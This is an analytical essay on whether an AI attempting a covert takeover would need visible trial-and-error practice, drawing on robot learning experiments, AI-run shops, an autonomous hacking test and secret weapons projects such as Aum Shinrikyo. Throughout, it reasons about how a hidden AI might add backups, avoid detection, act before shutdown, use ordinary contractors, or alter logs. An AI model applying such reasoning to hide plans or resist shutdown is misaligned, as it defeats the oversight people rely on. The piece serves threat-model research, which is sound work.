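An AI would have one advantage over a space probe, since it could change its plan along the way. Yudkowsky's account of the Viking 1 lander suggests a limit to this. In November 1982, NASA sent new software to the lander on Mars to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so no further correction could reach the lander. Similarly, an AI could correct its mistakes only while it had computers to run on, and people would try to switch those off first.

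### Whether a superintelligence would need less luck

When a reader of *Irretrievability* asked whether an AI would also have only one try, another answered that the gap in intelligence would make this unimportant, just as an adult who has to beat a baby at chess doesn't worry about having only one game. The commenter thought today's language models would face a real difficulty, because they can't plan reliably very far ahead and often make mistakes carrying out their plans.

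One objection to comparing a takeover to chess is that chess has fixed rules and a computer can check any position, while human society is full of feedback that nobody understands well. The first AI to attempt a takeover probably could not predict people's reactions perfectly. This objection is strong for an AI only somewhat more capable than people, but weaker for a vastly superior one, which might not need to predict every reaction if it had a good response to most of them.

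Another commenter gave an example with more evenly matched opponents. Yudkowsky describes how France fell in 1940 after German troops came through the weakly defended Ardennes forest. Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. To win a war, a side needs only to make fewer disastrous mistakes than its opponent. The Germans had also prepared for some of the hardest parts. To take the Belgian fortress of Eben-Emael, they developed an explosive that a soldier could carry and trained troops to land by glider.

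*Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a fuller answer from Yudkowsky's side. Like *Think Twice*, it argues that better thinking can replace many experiments, though not all. It adds that the number of trials people run depends partly on how much time and money each one takes. Software engineers test constantly because a test takes little of either, while the builders of space probes think much harder before a launch. The number of trials people have run may therefore overstate how many a project needs.

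The supplement also argues that existing data often contain the answer. Einstein's general theory of relativity had already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, so a careful reasoner could have accepted it before astronomers tested it on starlight during the eclipse of 1919. This is a good example of learning from facts already in hand, like those behind the ten problems in the factory. It gives less reason to think the other twelve could be worked out this way, because a planet's orbit is much simpler than a factory and astronomers had already made the measurements Einstein needed.

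A reasoner that is still unsure which theory is true can sometimes build something that will work either way. According to the supplement, the designers of the GPS satellites programmed them with two clocks, only one of which allowed for relativity.

Adding backups to a plan could greatly improve an AI's chance of succeeding on the first attempt, without any trials. Suppose a plan has ten parts, all of which must work, and each has an independent 90% chance of working the first time. The whole plan then has about a 35% chance of success (0.9¹⁰). If the AI adds an independent backup to each part, also with a 90% chance of working, each part fails only 1% of the time and the whole plan succeeds about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰).

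Backups are less useful if they tend to fail together. A second clock doesn't help if the rocket explodes, and people who discovered an AI's main plan might well cut off its alternatives too. Backups also take equipment and money, which makes them harder to hide. Even so, backups are the best reason to doubt that an AI would need as much practice as a human organisation, especially for parts of a plan that depend more on physics than on people.

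An AI might also act on warnings that human organisations ignore. French commanders disregarded war games suggesting that an attack through the Ardennes might succeed. A commenter on *Irretrievability* says that at least two people in the Soviet Union had calculated, in classified reports, how a reactor like Chernobyl's could explode in the circumstances in which it later did. According to the commenter, their superiors considered a technical fix too expensive and relied on instructions to the operators instead. An AI would have fewer officials to persuade, but it would still have to decide which of many possible dangers to devote its limited resources to.

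### How often first attempts succeed

First attempts have gone very well in some fields and badly in others. Eight countries have openly tested nuclear weapons, and all eight produced a nuclear explosion on their first test, although North Korea's in 2006 was much smaller than expected. These successes were not independent, because the later countries knew that a bomb was possible and some had information about earlier designs. Each country also chose when to test, and presumably waited until its scientists were fairly confident. An AI could also wait until it was fairly confident, as long as nobody replaced it first.

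New rockets have a more mixed record, even when engineers build them for the same purpose. The American Saturn V, which later carried astronauts to the moon, succeeded on its first flight in 1967. The Soviet N-1, also a moon rocket, flew four times and failed every time. One unforeseen flaw was that its control computer ran at the same frequency as a vibration from the engines, so the two parts clashed, much as the camera and the yellow boards did. American engineers fired the Saturn V's complete first stage on the ground before they flew it, but Soviet engineers never did this with the N-1. Such a test might have exposed several of the faults, but it would have needed an enormous test stand and been very loud.

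Students often build small satellites called cubesats from off-the-shelf parts. A former aerospace engineer, commenting on *Irretrievability*, reports that about half of the cubesats launched up to around 2009 never made contact or lost it within days. The failure rate later dropped to about a fifth. The engineer thinks this was mostly because a few companies launched many copies of designs they had worked hard on, and because other builders could buy components that had already flown. A student team's first satellite might therefore contain very little that was new.

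An AI could also buy proven components, which are plentiful in well-established industries. It would then need to learn only how they work together, though that is where the yellow boards and the N-1's computer caused trouble.

A first attempt can also succeed in a way that surprises the people who made it and attracts far more attention than a failure would have. In 1954 the United States tested a new thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Pacific. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) recounts that the bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The fallout caused deaths (the number is still disputed), exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation, and set off a major international incident.

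## Experiments on how fast AI systems learn by acting

People did the learning in factories and space programmes, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers published experiments in which AI systems practised with robots, shops and computer networks. These experiments show how many attempts the systems needed, how long the attempts took and how much people had to help. They are mainly relevant to the first three steps of the argument, because none of the systems was trying to hide a plan.

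### Practising in simulation

Practising on a real robot is slow and sometimes breaks it, so researchers often start in a simulator, with a virtual robot and surroundings that follow approximate physics. A learning program controls many virtual robots at once and adjusts itself to make success more likely. The researchers vary friction, weight, lighting and motor strength between attempts so that the program doesn't depend on exact values that the simulator may have wrong. They then load the trained program, which engineers call a policy, onto a real robot.

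A simulator can give a robot far more practice than it could get in its lifetime. In 2019, OpenAI gave a robot hand about 13,000 years of simulated experience with a Rubik's cube, but the real hand still failed at most of the hardest scrambles.

Some recent policies work well without any practice in the real world. The policy in *SimRetract* (2026) learned from simulated demonstrations to take over a retractor, a tool for holding a wound open, from a surgeon's hand. In 50 attempts on a real robot, it grasped the tool 90% of the time, compared with 94% in simulation. Each successful grasp took about ten seconds. The robot kept the tool in place during the handover in only 78% of attempts.

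But simulated results poorly predicted which features of the system mattered on the real robot. The researchers tested eight versions, which succeeded in 80–96% of simulated attempts and 22–90% of real ones. The version that did worst on the real robot lacked a mask that picks out the instrument in the camera image. Removing the mask lowered the success rate by six percentage points in simulation but by 68 on the real robot.

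Other robots also did worse after the move, by varying amounts. *UniBYD* (2025) gives results for a robot hand, and *Zero-HLM* (2026) compares two policies for a humanoid robot, one trained on simulated data and the other on real data.

| Robot and policy | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical robot, complete system | 94% | 90% |
| Surgical robot, without the mask | 88% | 22% |
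| Robot hand | above 95% | 62% |
| Humanoid, trained on simulated data | 39% | 35% |
| Humanoid, trained on real data | 31% | 40% |

Training the humanoid in simulation was nearly as useful as training it in the real world, though neither policy was reliable. The researchers could replay simulated movements successfully on the physical robot if they adjusted the objects by hand, so the movements were sound. The main problem was that the simulated images differed too much from real ones. The placer's camera had much the same problem with yellow circuit boards.

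A robot's mechanics also affect how closely its performance in the real world matches its performance in simulation. *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) tested seven models of humanoid robot by commanding them to walk at the same speed for ten seconds. All seven kept to the speed less accurately than they had in simulation, by widely varying amounts. The paper attributes some of the larger drops in accuracy to gearing and looser joints. *AGILE* (2026) reports that humanoids performed five tasks in the real world, including standing up and dancing, but only after its developers dealt with failures that came largely from inaccurate models of motors and physical contact.

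An AI that practised on its own equipment and then had to use somebody else's would have to cross two such gaps. *Learning to Fold* (2026) describes a contestant in a clothes-folding competition who had to do this. The contestant spent about three months in simulation, then had just over a week to get the policy working on a real robot, without access to the one the judges would use. Direct transfer failed because the cameras, joints and cloth behaved differently. The contestant had also wrongly believed for two to three months that the clothes were ordinary adult sizes. The entry still came second in the offline round, so a short period of real practice can recover a good deal of the performance lost in transfer.

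Researchers have found ways to get more out of each real attempt. The robot in *GraspTwin* (2026) rehearses a grasp in a virtual copy of the scene before it moves. Across 40 real attempts, its success rate differed from its simulated rate by 9.2%, while the rate of a rival system that couldn't refine its grasps this way fell by 27.7%. In *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026), a real robot made characteristic mistakes, such as hovering above a cube without picking it up. The researchers reproduced these mistakes in simulation and trained a correction there, which worked on the real robot straight away.

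Simulation can therefore replace real trials as the main way of learning, leaving them as a check on what the robot has learned, which takes few attempts. The surgical robot without its mask succeeded 88% of the time in simulation but 22% of the time in reality. In five real attempts, it would succeed at most twice about 93% of the time, while a robot with a true success rate of 88% would do that badly only about 1% of the time. If each attempt carried a 2% risk of exposure, five attempts would expose an AI about 10% of the time, compared with 98% for 200.

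This weakens the first step of the argument for tasks that engineers can simulate well, but does not remove it. Someone who skipped the five attempts would not have known how unreliable the robot was. Researchers also have much better simulators for objects than for people.

### Learning from real attempts

Robots can also improve by pooling what they learn from real work. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), 96 two-armed robots spent a day packing phones. Each robot had to put a manual, a cable, a charger, a case and a phone in the right places in a box and close the lid, which took about three minutes. The robots made 9,834 attempts between 10:37 and 18:30, with a one-hour break. The success rate rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured on two robots that had not taken part in the practice. People controlling the same kind of robot remotely succeeded 75% of the time.

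The operators marked each attempt as a success or a failure. When a robot failed, the learning program took up to three seconds of the robot's observations from shortly before the end of the attempt and searched for similar moments in successful attempts across the fleet. It then trained the shared policy more heavily on what the robots did in those moments. In a comparison with 16 robots, the success rate was 86.7% with this search and 64.2% without it, so the failed attempts helped even though the program never copied them.

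One robot working the same hours would have needed about 96 days to make as many attempts. The fleet lost little by working in parallel, because each robot could start its next attempt without waiting for the others. The researchers estimate that the fleet would have completed only a third as many attempts if every update had waited for the slowest robot.

After training with eight robots, the policy was worse at packing phones than when it started, perhaps because the robots had too few successes to learn from. It failed 16 of 120 test attempts after training with 16 robots, and two after training with 96. Failures therefore fell by about 55% with each doubling of the fleet, compared with a 19% fall in defects per doubling at the car plant, but the 55% figure is very uncertain because there were so few failures.

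Robots now need far less practice than they once did. In 2016, Google researchers used up to 14 robot arms over two months to collect about 800,000 attempts at picking up objects. The phone-packing fleet made about an eightieth as many attempts at a longer task. It needed fewer partly because it started with a general-purpose model and had already learned from human demonstrations and corrections. The corrections had raised average success on five tasks from 36% to 81% before the robots began to learn from their own attempts.

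The robots needed people throughout the day to judge every attempt, rearrange the objects afterwards and watch for danger, and they stopped when those people went to lunch. The equipment had a fault every 22 minutes on average. The robots lost only 1.3% of their time to these faults, because the rest of the fleet kept working, but operators still had to repair hardware.

The experiment is strong evidence that an AI with enough machines would not need long to learn repetitive physical tasks. The robots also failed in plain view of their operators, about a thousand times if the failure rate fell steadily over the day. The operators expected these failures and treated them as data. A hidden AI would have to judge its own attempts and reset its own equipment, while an AI with a packing contract could get people to do both.

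### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

Packing a phone takes three minutes whoever does it, but many experiments in chemistry and biology take hours or days. Automated laboratories are meant to make better use of that time. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how they automate trial and error. A program selects experiments, laboratory machines carry them out, and the program uses the results to select the next ones.

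In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used this approach to cut the cost of producing a test protein by about 40%. OpenAI's GPT-5 chose recipes for making the protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures in six rounds. Testing them one after another would have taken about four years even at an hour each, but running thousands together reduced this to months. People still handled the chemicals and improved the laboratory procedures.

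Most such systems work only within a narrow setting that people have prepared. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, gives the older example of ChemCrow, which connected a language model to 18 chemistry tools. It made selected compounds by following a workflow that experts had designed. The review concludes that AI can automate parts of the experimental cycle on a limited set of equipment, but that nobody has yet demonstrated a general AI scientist that works unattended. A highly automated laboratory may still be unable to handle an unfamiliar material.

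An automated laboratory can also fail without detecting it. In 2023, researchers at A-Lab in California reported that their robots had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists later argued that the software had misread the X-ray measurements and that the laboratory had found no new materials. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) argues more generally that a laboratory cannot detect a kind of failure that its instruments do not measure, however little human help it needs.

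Unmeasured failures lower the risk of detection, since observers reading the same data would miss them too. But they also harm the AI, which would base its next experiment on a false belief. An AI preparing a weapon that had to work the first time would therefore need extra measurements or independent tests, and either would take more time.

### Running a shop

Customers and suppliers are harder to speed up than chemical reactions. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a version of the Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat message. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, did the physical work.

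Claudius lost money in the first phase. Anthropic reports that it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, sold metal cubes at a loss, and passed up an offer of $100 for soft drinks that it could have bought for $15. It did not reliably learn from experience. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius announced it would end discounts, then offered them again within days.

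By December 2025, the shop rarely had a losing week. Anthropic had switched to newer models, given Claudius better records of customers and costs, and made it check prices and delivery times before answering requests. Like the car plant, the shop improved through changes to its equipment and procedures, but people made most of those changes.

A hidden AI would have to correct its own bad habits, and copies of itself might not be much help. Anthropic added a second AI agent as the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the new agent tripled refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Both were ready to agree to a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such deals.

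Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that, about a year after the first machine opened, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that people could do much better at vending. Petersson has a commercial interest in that view, and another of his agents did less well in a trial with about 25 journalists. It lost track of several orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and ordered everything the night before the event. Petersson said that such agents handle a single task well but struggle with a hundred requests at once.

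Running a full-sized shop has proved harder. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease in San Francisco, and told it to make a profit. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that less than two weeks after the opening, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. The shop lost almost $40,000 in five months, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект вперше звільнив людину* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a report in *TIME*.

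Luna's mistakes often came from not using information it already had. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* describes how Luna wrote an attendance policy, then lost track of it while an employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissing the employee only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. It also lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in.

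At a café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, employees easily noticed an AI manager's mistakes. It ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. Willison (2026) recounts that the baristas displayed its strangest purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

These businesses support the second and third steps of the argument better than the robots do. A shop has to wait for deliveries and customers, and employees, suppliers and journalists see its mistakes. But people attributed the mistakes to incompetence, probably correctly, and would have had little reason to think otherwise if the agent had been learning about supply chains for some hidden purpose. The evidence on speed may also soon be out of date, since Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the strongest models of late 2026.

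### Practising on a private copy

Practising on software is much easier, because an AI agent can test a change on a private copy of a program and delete the copy if the test fails. It can work on many copies at once if it has enough computing power. Customers don't see the failures, but the developer can if it keeps records and checks them.

Newer models may also need fewer attempts. ARC-AGI-3 tests players on unfamiliar computer games without instructions, so they have to discover the rules by acting. OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model used fewer actions than a human baseline on 96% of the levels. This is evidence that AI doesn't always need far more experience than people do. But Luna's decisions about stock and staff often lacked the clear, immediate results that actions in a computer game have.

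*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, provides the clearest recent result for digital work. The institute tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, with the twelfth stopped by an infrastructure problem, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

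Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's blog post gives a median cost of $168. At that price, 100 runs would cost about $16,800, and with enough computers they could all take place at the same time. Every run succeeded, including the first. The model had learned what it needed before that run, so it spent no time practising on this network.

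The test was in some ways easier than a real attack because the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A private copy of a real network would be useful only if it closely matched the original, since even a small mismatch can matter a lot, as the surgical robot without its mask shows. The copy also could not show how the defenders would respond.

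Even so, the result greatly weakens the first three steps of the argument as it applies to plans that rely on hacking. It also shows that people can get a warning without waiting for an AI to fail. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wanted organisations to reassess their resilience immediately.

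How long an AI would need to practise and who would see it fail therefore depend heavily on the kinds of work its plan involves.

| Setting | Trials | Time per trial | Scope for running in parallel | Visibility of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots trained in simulation | Very many simulated attempts, then perhaps five to 50 real ones as a check | Seconds to minutes for a real attempt | Very large in simulation | Low until the real attempts begin |
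| Robots learning from real work | 9,834 in one day for phone packing | About 3 minutes | Limited by the number of robots and of people to reset them | High, because operators judge every attempt |
| Automated laboratories | More than 36,000 in six rounds for protein production | Often hours or days | Thousands per round with enough equipment | Moderate, and low for anything the instruments do not measure |
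| AI-run shops | Months of daily decisions | Days for a delivery, months for a profit | Low within one shop, though an AI could run several | High, because staff and customers see the mistakes |
| Digital work | Sometimes none before the first success | Seconds for a simple software test, hours for a network | Limited mainly by computing power | Low for outsiders, higher for a developer that checks its records |

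## Whether the failures of secret weapons projects gave them away

None of the AI systems in those experiments had anything to hide. Weapons projects provide the closest historical record of people who had to learn by trial and error in secret. To assess whether failures exposed these projects, this section separates three events: a sign of the project became visible, somebody recognised what it meant, and somebody acted on it successfully. These events match the last three steps of the argument, and years sometimes passed between one and the next.

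### Aum Shinrikyo

On 20 March 1995, members of the Japanese religious cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring more than 6,000. By then the cult had been trying to make biological and chemical weapons for about five years. Former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig and his colleagues interviewed cult members, some of them on death row, for a Center for a New American Security report, and much of what outsiders know about this work comes from those interviews. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* summarises their findings.

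In 1990 members of Aum Shinrikyo drove around Tokyo spraying what they hoped was a deadly poison near parliament, the Imperial Palace and other targets. Nobody seems to have fallen ill, even among members who accidentally exposed themselves, and the police noticed nothing. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, acknowledges that some of the cult's releases may have caused illness that doctors attributed to something else. Either way, this counts against the third step of the argument, that some trials fail visibly, because the cult's most complete failures harmed nobody and were therefore the hardest to detect.

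That autumn, police arrested three of the cult's leaders for buying land fraudulently, without knowing that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on it. The leaders thought a raid was coming and dismantled their weapons facilities. This delayed the cult's work on biological weapons by more than a year, until 1992.

*Bacillus anthracis Bioterrorism Incident, Kameido, Tokyo, 1993* (Takahashi, Keim and colleagues, 2004) reconstructs the cult's most conspicuous failure, which took place in a district of eastern Tokyo. On 29 June 1993 five residents complained of a foul smell, which officials traced to the cult's eight-storey headquarters. Members refused to let the officials inspect the inside. On 1 July neighbours saw mist coming from the roof, and the environmental health office received 118 complaints in one day. Officials took photographs, then collected and refrigerated some of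 the fluid that had run down the building. The next morning the residents' demands forced the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara, to agree to stop and to vacate the building. When officials inspected it two weeks later, the equipment was gone.

Members had been trying to start an anthrax epidemic, but they failed completely, and as far as anyone knows, nobody caught the disease. The neighbours complained about the smell and put an end to the trial within four days. Officials thought they were dealing with a nuisance, so they had no reason to look for anthrax. The public learned the truth in May 1996, and no laboratory tested the refrigerated sample for microbes until after November 1999.

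Takashi Kakimi took charge of the National Police Agency's Criminal Affairs Bureau two months after the Kameido incident. He told The Japan Times (2025) that the agency did not recognise the cult as dangerous at the time. Other signs had come earlier, in 1989, when families began complaining that the cult kidnapped and assaulted people, and a lawyer who represented them disappeared with his wife and baby son, all three murdered by cult members.

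On 27 June 1994 the cult released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, next to a dormitory where three judges lived who were about to rule on a lawsuit against the cult. Eight people died, and hundreds more were injured or fell ill. According to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), the cult's chief chemist later told police that the attack was also a test run. The police at first focused on a local man who kept chemicals at home. But Schreiber (2026), a journalist who was collecting material on the cult at the time, recounts that within a month detectives had also traced purchases of sarin ingredients to one of the cult's front companies.

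Less than two weeks after Matsumoto, a strange smell spread from the cult's compound near Mount Fuji and apparently killed nearby plants. Cult members turned away the police officers who came, and the police did not investigate further. The Senate investigators report a suggestion that the visit nevertheless frightened the cult into destroying the truck it had used in Matsumoto, which was its only tested means of releasing the gas. If so, the visit may have saved many lives in Tokyo even though the police found nothing, because the cult had to improvise another way to release the gas there.

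### Four months between recognition and the raid

The police eventually worked out what the cult was making. In October 1994 a detective disguised as a hiker picking wild vegetables collected soil outside the compound, and on 16 November the police laboratory reported traces of sarin in it. The Asahi Shimbun's *Ex-NPA official regrets allowing Aum cult to ‘go on the offensive’* (2025), which draws on interviews with Kakimi, describes the police response. Nine days after the laboratory's report, his bureau drew up a plan to search the cult's premises within two to three months. On 15 December the agency's leaders discussed the plan for an hour and decided that a search was premature.

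By January the danger was public knowledge. The *Yomiuri Shimbun* newspaper reported the soil result on its front page on New Year's Day. Later that month a magazine published a report in which Olson, an American weapons specialist, warned that the Tokyo subway was vulnerable to a gas attack and that the people responsible for the Matsumoto attack would next choose a larger target.

According to a review of Kakimi's book on the case, *Why Couldn't the Subway Gas Attacks Be Prevented?*, the police were slow partly because they feared for the lives of officers who would have to enter a nerve gas plant, and because they needed protective clothing from the Defense Agency. The Tokyo police had enough investigators for such a large operation, but they had no jurisdiction because none of the known crimes had taken place in Tokyo. They gained it on 28 February, when Aum members abducted a man there,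 who died while they held him. Senior officers then set a raid for 22 March.

The cult learned that a raid was coming and attacked the subway two days beforehand. It may have been tipped off, since six of its followers worked for the Tokyo police, but a weekly magazine had also reported that a raid was being prepared. Asahara could no longer practise first, because the raid would have ended the project. The attack was hurried. Chemical weapons experts told Senate investigators that tens of thousands of people could have died if the cult had prepared its sarin properly and released it more effectively. An AI that discovered plans to shut it down could face the same choice, and might also prefer a poor attempt to none.

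Bleek thinks that much of what the cult lacked was specialised practical knowledge. It had millions of dollars, a doctor, and a biologist who had done doctoral research on viruses, but nobody with enough experience of handling the organisms it wanted to use. This supports the first step of the argument, although Bleek blames the cult's own bungling just as much. He also thinks that getting away with its earlier crimes encouraged the cult, and that a firm response to small offences might have prevented larger ones.

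### Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972. In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk began to die of anthrax, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, a later review of such incidents, gives the Soviet count as 96 cases and 66 deaths. It says the true numbers remain unknown, partly because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

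In fact anthrax had escaped from a military plant in the city. The accident happened during production, not a trial, but it killed dozens of people in a large city, which is the sort of failure that ought to give a project away. It did raise suspicion abroad, and by March 1980 the United States had accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty and the Soviet news agency Tass had replied with an article called "A Germ of Lying". American intelligence analysts quickly rejected the story about meat, according to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. But the story was hard to disprove from a distance, because anthrax occurred naturally in the region's animals.

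Soviet officials kept to their explanation for more than a decade, and the country continued to run a huge secret biological weapons programme. In 1992, after the Soviet Union broke up, the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) then provided strong scientific evidence of this. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the plant, and farm animals had died farther along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak.

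American analysts therefore recognised the sign in less than a year, but they could not inspect or close the plant, and the people who could have closed it were hiding it.

### South Africa's test site

South Africa's nuclear weapons project was detected before it had carried out any tests. In the summer of 1977 a Soviet spy satellite discovered two deep shafts in the Kalahari Desert that South Africa had drilled for underground nuclear explosions. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* reports that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to the British prime minister about a week later, on 8 August. The Americans appear to have had similar pictures but had not told Britain. Brezhnev also wrote to President Jimmy Carter, asking for "energetic efforts" to stop another country from acquiring nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive's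 *The Discovery of South Africa’s Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023).

After an international outcry, South Africa abandoned the test but went on to build six nuclear weapons, which it revealed only in 1993, after it had dismantled them. Richelson (2006), in *Spying on the Bomb*, concludes from declassified documents that American intelligence never penetrated the weapons programme, even though it knew about the test site.

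Foreign pressure led South Africa to cancel its most conspicuous test, but the project continued. South Africa could do without the test because other countries' first nuclear tests had nearly all succeeded. An AI under suspicion might likewise cancel its most visible experiment and continue with simulations and tests of single parts. It would be less sure that its plan would work, but people might wrongly believe they had stopped the plan.

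Observers can disagree about a sign even when they are looking for it. On 22 September 1979, an American satellite recorded a flash over the South Atlantic. A CIA-sponsored panel of scientists thought it was probably a nuclear test. A White House panel thought it probably was not, and a senior intelligence official later called that panel's study a "whitewash". History News Network reports that experts still argue about the flash, including whether Israel carried out a test with South African help.

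### Iraq, and two projects that detection ended

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s. The British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that their reports gave no sign that Iraq was diverting significant amounts of material (Hansard, 1991). But Iraq had built a second set of nuclear facilities close to the declared ones, and the inspectors discovered how far this work had advanced only after the Gulf War of 1991. According to the British government's Iraq Inquiry, if the war had not interrupted the work, Iraq could have had its first nuclear weapon by 1993, two years earlier than British intelligence had thought.

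There had been plenty of reasons to suspect Iraq. An article from the University of Melbourne (2022) lists press reports of nuclear smuggling, unexplained events at Iraqi nuclear sites and Saddam Hussein's own statements that he wanted nuclear weapons. Israel had also bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Yet Iraq received no extra scrutiny, partly because the rules did not allow inspectors to consider press reports. The IAEA later wrote that the mistake had been to run a system that could not find activities a government did not declare.

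After Iraq's defeat, inspectors had much wider powers. By the end of 1992 they had supervised the destruction of many of the large installations, and the removal of Iraq's bomb material to Russia was mostly complete. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, judges that inspections then deterred Iraq from starting again until the inspectors left in late 1998, and that without them Iraq would have acquired a significant number of nuclear weapons. Detection ended this project, but the inspectors got their powers from a war that Iraq started by invading Kuwait. If Iraq had not invaded, the old inspections would presumably have continued and Iraq might well have finished a bomb.

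An informant, rather than a failed trial, gave away Taiwan's nuclear weapons project. Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been secretly informing the CIA, left for the United States in January 1988. The American government then pressed Taiwan to shut down the reactor involved. Taiwan relied on the United States for its defence, so it was in no position to refuse, and the project ended that year.

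People who recognise one danger late can be too quick to see the next. The Iraq Inquiry found that after the surprise of 1991, British intelligence tended to assume the worst about Iraq's capabilities. The United States and Britain invaded in 2003 partly because they believed Iraq still had banned weapons, but they found no active nuclear weapons programme.

### How long each stage took

| Project | First visible sign | Recognition | Action |
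|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo, Kameido release | June 1993 | After the attack of March 1995, at least 20 months later | Neighbours stopped the release within four days, but nobody stopped the project |
| Aum Shinrikyo, smell at the compound | July 1994 | November 1994, about four months later | Raid in March 1995, about four months after recognition and two days after the attack |
| Sverdlovsk | April 1979 | By March 1980, less than a year later | No successful action from abroad, and no official admission until 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up |
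| South African test site | By about 1 August 1977 | Within about a week of the satellite discovery | Test abandoned after the outcry, but six bombs built |
| Iraq | From 1981 | Mid-1991, about ten years after the earliest sign | Project mostly dismantled by the end of 1992, about 18 months after recognition |

Recognition was quickest in South Africa because shafts of that kind in an empty desert had hardly any innocent use, and a superpower was looking for them. It was much slower where someone could offer an ordinary explanation, such as bad meat or a smelly building. But quick recognition did not reliably stop a project. Soviet secrecy protected the plant at Sverdlovsk, and in Japan the police had the power to act but spent four months organising themselves.

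The dates are less exact than they look because a smell or a press report seems much more meaningful to someone who knows what happened later. The police in Yamanashi presumably received many complaints about smells that had nothing to do with nerve gas.

### Projects that nobody discovered

Historians can only count the projects they know about. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* lists Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in an illegal state biological weapons programme since 1975, but describes it as nearly certain that there were several others. Bleek knows of only two attempts by groups or individuals outside government to make and spread biological weapons of the kind Aum Shinrikyo wanted.

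Kameido shows how easily a case can go missing from the record. If the cult had broken up in 1993, the only traces would have been some complaints about a smell and a test tube in an official refrigerator. Investigators learned what had happened because the cult later killed people with a different weapon, which led them to re-examine its past.

Projects that historians don't know about could bias the record in either direction. Suppose there have been 20 secret projects, historians know of ten, and failures exposed five of those ten in time to stop them. Failures then appear to stop half of all projects. If the ten unknown projects all ran their course unnoticed, the true share is a quarter. But intelligence agencies also keep quiet about their successes, and if they secretly stopped five of the unknown projects after spotting a failure, the true share is half. The known cases are therefore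 good evidence that each kind of delay can happen, but we can't use them to estimate reliably how often it does.

### How an AI's project would differ

Secrecy slowed Aum Shinrikyo's learning. The cult avoided legitimate suppliers of biological material because it feared police could trace the orders, and it probably never obtained what it needed. Detectives still traced the cult through chemicals it bought using a front company. An AI with an ordinary job in a chemical firm could order supplies through the firm's usual contractors, for products the firm really sold. The people doing the physical work would not need to know what else their work was for. Many of the cult's followers seem to have staffed its weapons facilities without understanding what they were making.

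But the cult, like Taiwan's government, could not rely on everyone's loyalty. In autumn 1994, journalists began receiving anonymous letters, perhaps from a former member, that accused the cult of the Matsumoto attack, and an informant inside the cult tipped off the police. An AI working with copies of itself might have no such informants, because the copies would probably share its aims. It would have to trust only the people it needed to involve, and they might know too little to expose it. A developer could offer one of the copies a deal to inform on the others, as Redwood Research has suggested, but nobody knows whether that would work.

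Digital records could partly make up for the lack of informants. The Kameido sample contained the evidence for six years before anyone tested it. If a developer keeps full logs of what its AI does, investigators can search years of earlier activity in hours once anyone becomes suspicious, perhaps with another AI's help. Something that looked like an ordinary fault at the time might then fit a pattern. The logs would be less useful if the AI could alter them or reason without writing its reasoning down. They would also cover only computers that the developer controlled, so investigators would have the same problem as the inspectors who saw only Iraq's declared sites.

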